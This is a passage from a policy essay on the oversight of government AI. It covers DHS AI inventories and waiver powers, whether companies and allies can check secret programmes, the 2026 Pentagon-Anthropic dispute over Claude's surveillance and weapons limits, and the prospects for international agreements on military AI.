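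The entries described in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) show how both findings can be true. ICE uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from their faces and fingerprints. When asked whether it monitors the app for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE answered yes and said its protocols were sufficient, which is the kind of boilerplate Patel feared. It gave no results or error rate. It also said that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which Customs and Border Protection operates. The form is complete, but a reader cannot tell from it how often the app identifies the wrong person.

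Agencies can also avoid the safeguards by deciding that a tool is not high-impact. ICE's ELITE tool extracts addresses from warrants and criminal records so that officers can find people. DHS first presumed the tool was high-impact and then decided it was not, noting that officers review the leads before acting. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defence a fallacy, because AI influences the decisions of the people who review its output.

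The same problem could defeat Deeks's statute. In the targeting example above, a commander approves every strike, so the military could say that the tool is never the principal basis for one, even if commanders accepted nearly every target they received. Congress would do better to define high-risk AI by its purpose and to include any tool that helps choose people to kill or detain, even if a person makes the final decision.

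Changes to the inventory have also been hard to follow. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department posted an update in July 2026, months after an April 3 deadline. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the risk information it had already filled in. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot" status, which can exempt a tool from the safeguards, although the department said the reader had been operating since September 2025. The update also showed that an AI translator for immigration interviews had been in use for about a year, though the earlier version had listed it as not yet deployed.

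Agencies have left some AI tools out of their public inventories. An inspector general found 66 uses that the department had omitted from its public reporting without formal justification, EconoTimes reports. Records that advocacy groups obtained in a lawsuit show that ICE was running roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23, according to Lawfare. President Biden was in office then, so the gaps did not begin under his successor. The Justice Department says its own inventory is incomplete because it withholds restricted information, as FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* notes.

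Patel's idea still has some value. FedScoop found the deleted safeguards by comparing two public versions of the list, and the inspector general found the missing tools by comparing the public list with an internal one. Nobody outside the government could make either comparison for a classified inventory. Someone with a clearance would therefore need to check Patel's proposed summaries against the full inventory, and would need the job protection and direct access to Congress that she also recommends.

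But under a directive that took effect in September 2026, Homeland Security's chief AI officer can waive any of the department's AI rules, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance, Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Levinson-Waldman called the provision a loophole "big enough to drive a truck through". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another civil liberties group, objected that the officer doesn't need independent review, doesn't have to tell Congress or the public, and can leave a waiver in place indefinitely.

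Patel worried about giving one official the job of both promoting and policing AI, and that official can now waive the rules. The administration could have limited that power. Trump's June memorandum let agencies make exceptions to a rule about ending contracts with certain AI companies, but it capped each exception at one year and required agency heads to report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. Homeland Security could adopt similar limits for surveillance, and Congress could require the reports to go to its committees too.

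## Could companies, allies or international rules fill the gap?

Deeks's main proposals need Congress to act. Patel notes that Deeks admits in the book that legislators may have little interest in restraining AI, because both parties see it as the key to winning a new cold war with China. Rozenshtein went further, saying politicians might regret an accident like the bombed village in Deeks's example but would not slow down while the race with China went on.

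Deeks conceded that he might well be right, but she gave two reasons why the United States might still be careful. First, allies in NATO or the Five Eyes intelligence partnership may be more cautious, partly for legal reasons, and Washington may listen because it needs their help. Second, lawful, well-tested systems could give the country an advantage, an idea she credited to Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, and Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. American forces would be comfortable using such systems, and foreign governments might prefer them to less tested Chinese ones. She wondered whether this was "too Pollyannaish".

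The self-interest argument works best for reliability. No commander wants a drone that attacks its own side, so the military has a reason to pay for testing regardless of what Congress does. But a reliable system can still help an agency break the law, for instance by correctly identifying everyone who attended a protest, and some foreign buyers would want it for that purpose.

### Outsiders the government needs

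Deeks's hopes for allies go back to her 2020 Virginia Law Review article, *Secrecy Surrogates*. She argued that companies, allies, and states and localities had begun to watch the executive on the public's behalf, as Congress and the courts do. These groups learn some of the executive's secrets because the executive needs their help.

Suppose foreign hackers are attacking a company's email servers, and officials want the company to act on classified intelligence about who the hackers are. The officials have to persuade the company's analysts, who may have better data. The company can tell them the evidence is weak, decline to help or go to court, without leaking anything. Deeks borrowed a distinction from the law professor David Pozen, who calls a secret deep if only a small group of similar officials know it exists. Telling a company or an ally makes the secret shallower, and a more varied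 group is more likely to include someone who objects.

She called her conclusions tentative because so little of the evidence is public. In one of her examples, allies resisted when the first Trump administration spent more than a year urging them to keep equipment from the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G networks. This shows that allies will question American intelligence, but they were deciding about their own phone networks and would find it harder to restrain an American operation. If the United States wanted to fly AI-guided drones from a British base, British lawyers could ask how the software distinguished fighters from civilians. Britain could refuse the use of the base if the answer was poor, but it would have no such power over a cyberattack launched from Maryland.

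Allies would also usually object in private, so the public would learn little. The European Union's AI Act gives European governments little to insist on, because it excludes defence entirely (Constantin 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). States and localities are the least proven of the three. Deeks found few public examples of them challenging secret federal work on cyber operations or elections.

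Patel's review rejects the idea that technology companies will be much of a check, though it does not assess allies or states. To counter Deeks, Patel cites Deeks's own point that companies make the double black box worse, because they may be careless or untruthful about their training data, exaggerate how well their systems work, or refuse to share data and algorithms with the government. Patel adds that AI companies promote military AI as a national necessity and warn that regulation would hold back innovation.

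AI companies may also have less leverage over the government than the companies in *Secrecy Surrogates*. Those companies mostly owned networks that the government wanted to protect, and it could not easily replace them, whereas an AI company is often a supplier with competitors. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to generate targets, after thousands of its employees protested. Toh and Mullins (2026) recount in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the data company Palantir quickly took over the contract. Palantir now owns the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform developed with public money, and licenses it to the military and its allies. Toh and Mullins argue that the military has limited ability to oversee the models and data behind its decisions because it mostly rents such tools. Amos Toh is a colleague of Patel's at the Brennan Center,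 and the article supports her view that companies deepen the opacity. It also weakens Deeks's hopes for allies, since some of them now depend on the same supplier.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 one company tried to restrain the military. Anthropic's AI model Claude was the first of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks, under a contract that prohibited its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the terms, and Anthropic refused.

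On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and bar defence contractors, suppliers and partners from working with it. Formal notice followed on March 4. Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, calls this unprecedented against an American company.

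Anthropic had seemed to be in a strong position, but the government could also threaten its business with other companies. Until just before the dispute came to a head, Claude was the only large language model cleared for classified work. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* pointed out that replacing Claude would be troublesome, and that Anthropic could easily give up a $200 million contract because it expected $18 billion in revenue that year. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) had warned that being the only supplier gave Anthropic some leverage but also "exploitable pressure points".

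The Pentagon also found other suppliers. In May it announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said 90 percent of the classified AI workload had been moved off Anthropic's systems. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement, but they cited reports of difficulty from March. Michael's figure is newer, though he had a strong incentive to play down the military's dependence on a company it was trying to remove.

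The courts have disagreed about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found it to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude.

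Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to reconsider, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because that court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

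Patel was largely right about the result, since eight companies made deals and one held out. But she had doubted that companies would want to restrain the government, and Anthropic did, despite considerable harm to itself. Deeks had warned in *Secrecy Surrogates* that outsiders can check the executive only while it needs their cooperation, which is why Anthropic's refusal didn't hold the Pentagon back. The dispute also showed that the executive can work to end that need and punish a company in the meantime. If the appeals court's decision stands, the next company will have less reason to refuse.

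The refusal helped in a way Deeks would value, by turning a contract negotiation over classified systems into a public argument about surveillance and autonomous weapons, which judges and congressional researchers then examined. However, a company can object only to abuses it knows about. The dispute showed what a supplier can refuse, but not whether it can tell how an agency uses its model once the model is inside a classified network.

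Michael also objected that the rules of the American military should not be "in the hands of one private company". Deeks had noted in 2020 that these outsiders have no constitutional relationship to the public. Voters did not choose Anthropic's limits, and Anthropic could change them. It had loosened its terms for national security customers before the dispute. Anthropic, despite its refusal, is also part of the industry Patel distrusts. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, includes it among four AI companies with an "intimate relationship" with the military.

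Searches found no comment by Deeks on the dispute. She lectured at Carnegie Mellon that spring, and Handrinos's account of the lecture, published weeks after the formal notice, quotes her saying that outsiders such as companies "sometimes have some leverage over the executive". The account does not mention Anthropic.

### What "lawful use" leaves open

Patel wrote about the dispute in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, which Just Security published in July 2026, but she does not return to the book there. She asks what counts as mass domestic surveillance, since the Pentagon says existing law and policy already forbid it, and OpenAI says its own Pentagon deal bans it.

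She answers that the government leaves out a great deal, including records it buys from data brokers and Americans' messages it sweeps up in foreign intelligence programmes. For example, US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The Supreme Court requires a warrant when the government compels a phone company to hand over detailed location records, but agencies maintain that this rule does not apply to data they buy.

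Language models make such data more useful. Older tools mostly linked records through a shared name or phone number. A language model can also help identify people from what they write and how they write it, and an analyst could ask one which people in a dataset were likely to attend a protest against ICE. Patel warns that the answers could be wrong, and that an analyst may be more afraid of being blamed for ignoring a warning than for acting on a false one.

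A company and the Pentagon could therefore both promise not to conduct mass surveillance and mean different things by it. Anthropic's position also left out some of what worries Patel. The Spokesman-Review, citing the New York Times, reports that the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans but agreed that the National Security Agency could use it on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Patel's follow-up, *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), argues that using language models on this kind of material erodes the rules that protect Americans.

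Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) observed that permission for any legal use gives the Pentagon sweeping discretion, because Congress has not set clear limits. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never took it up. If it had become law, permission for "any lawful use" would not have covered some of what Anthropic was refusing to do. The bill had support from both parties, so the consensus on China does not block every limit on surveillance, even if it protects weapons programmes.

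### Nuclear weapons or cyber tools?

Governments could also agree to give up some uses of AI, which would leave fewer secret programmes to oversee. Deeks thinks talks on such agreements are worthwhile but doubts they will achieve much. People who hope for a treaty often argue that if the United States and the Soviet Union could limit nuclear weapons during the Cold War, rival powers can limit AI too.

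Deeks told Rozenshtein that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misplaced. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, governments build them, they have few civilian uses, and inspectors can count them. AI is close to the opposite. An inspector who finds a missile can record its location and check a year later whether it is still there. But an inspector who examines a program that sorts satellite images might be unable to tell whether its owner used it to find crops or targets, or how many other copies existed.

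This argument is convincing for most military software, but less so for the largest AI models, which developers train in huge data centres that are hard to hide. Governments might be able to monitor those data centres, but they would not learn from this how an army used a finished model.

Deeks thinks cyber operations are a better guide, and progress there has been modest and uneven. States broadly agree that existing international law applies to cyber operations but still argue about how. Large groups of countries have negotiated vague, non-binding norms at the United Nations. She sees similar work on AI weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. She expects more detailed commitments from small coalitions such as NATO and the Five Eyes, perhaps on testing or on approval by senior officials. Individual governments may announce their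 own policies, impose sanctions for misuse, and occasionally bring criminal charges.

The small coalitions seem the most promising because their members already share secrets. But Deeks expects them to work in private, so they might make AI safer without making governments more answerable to the public. They would also leave out China and Russia. She thinks the main obstacle to anything broader is that the countries that have the most powerful tools, or most want to build them, do not trust one another to comply.

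Patel says Deeks is probably right to be sceptical. The United States firmly opposes a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and even governments that favour one have made only vague commitments. But Patel argues that international norms often take decades of negotiation and pressure. After the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, the General Assembly took 18 years to approve the text of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and it was another 10 before enough states had joined for it to take effect. Patel sees the campaign against "killer robots", the summits on AI safety and the UN secretary-general's consultations on autonomous weapons as early steps in a similar effort.

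Her example is a good reason not to treat slow progress as failure, but it also shows how little a treaty may bind the most powerful countries. The United States did not ratify the covenant until 1992, and China signed it in 1998 without ratifying it. Weapons are even harder to limit by treaty, because a country that gives up an autonomous weapon may lose military advantage to a rival that keeps it, whereas respecting citizens' rights carries no such risk. Patel's timetable would also be too slow for the programmes Deeks worries about. If AI norms took as long as the covenant did, a process that began when the book came out would produce a binding treaty in 2053.
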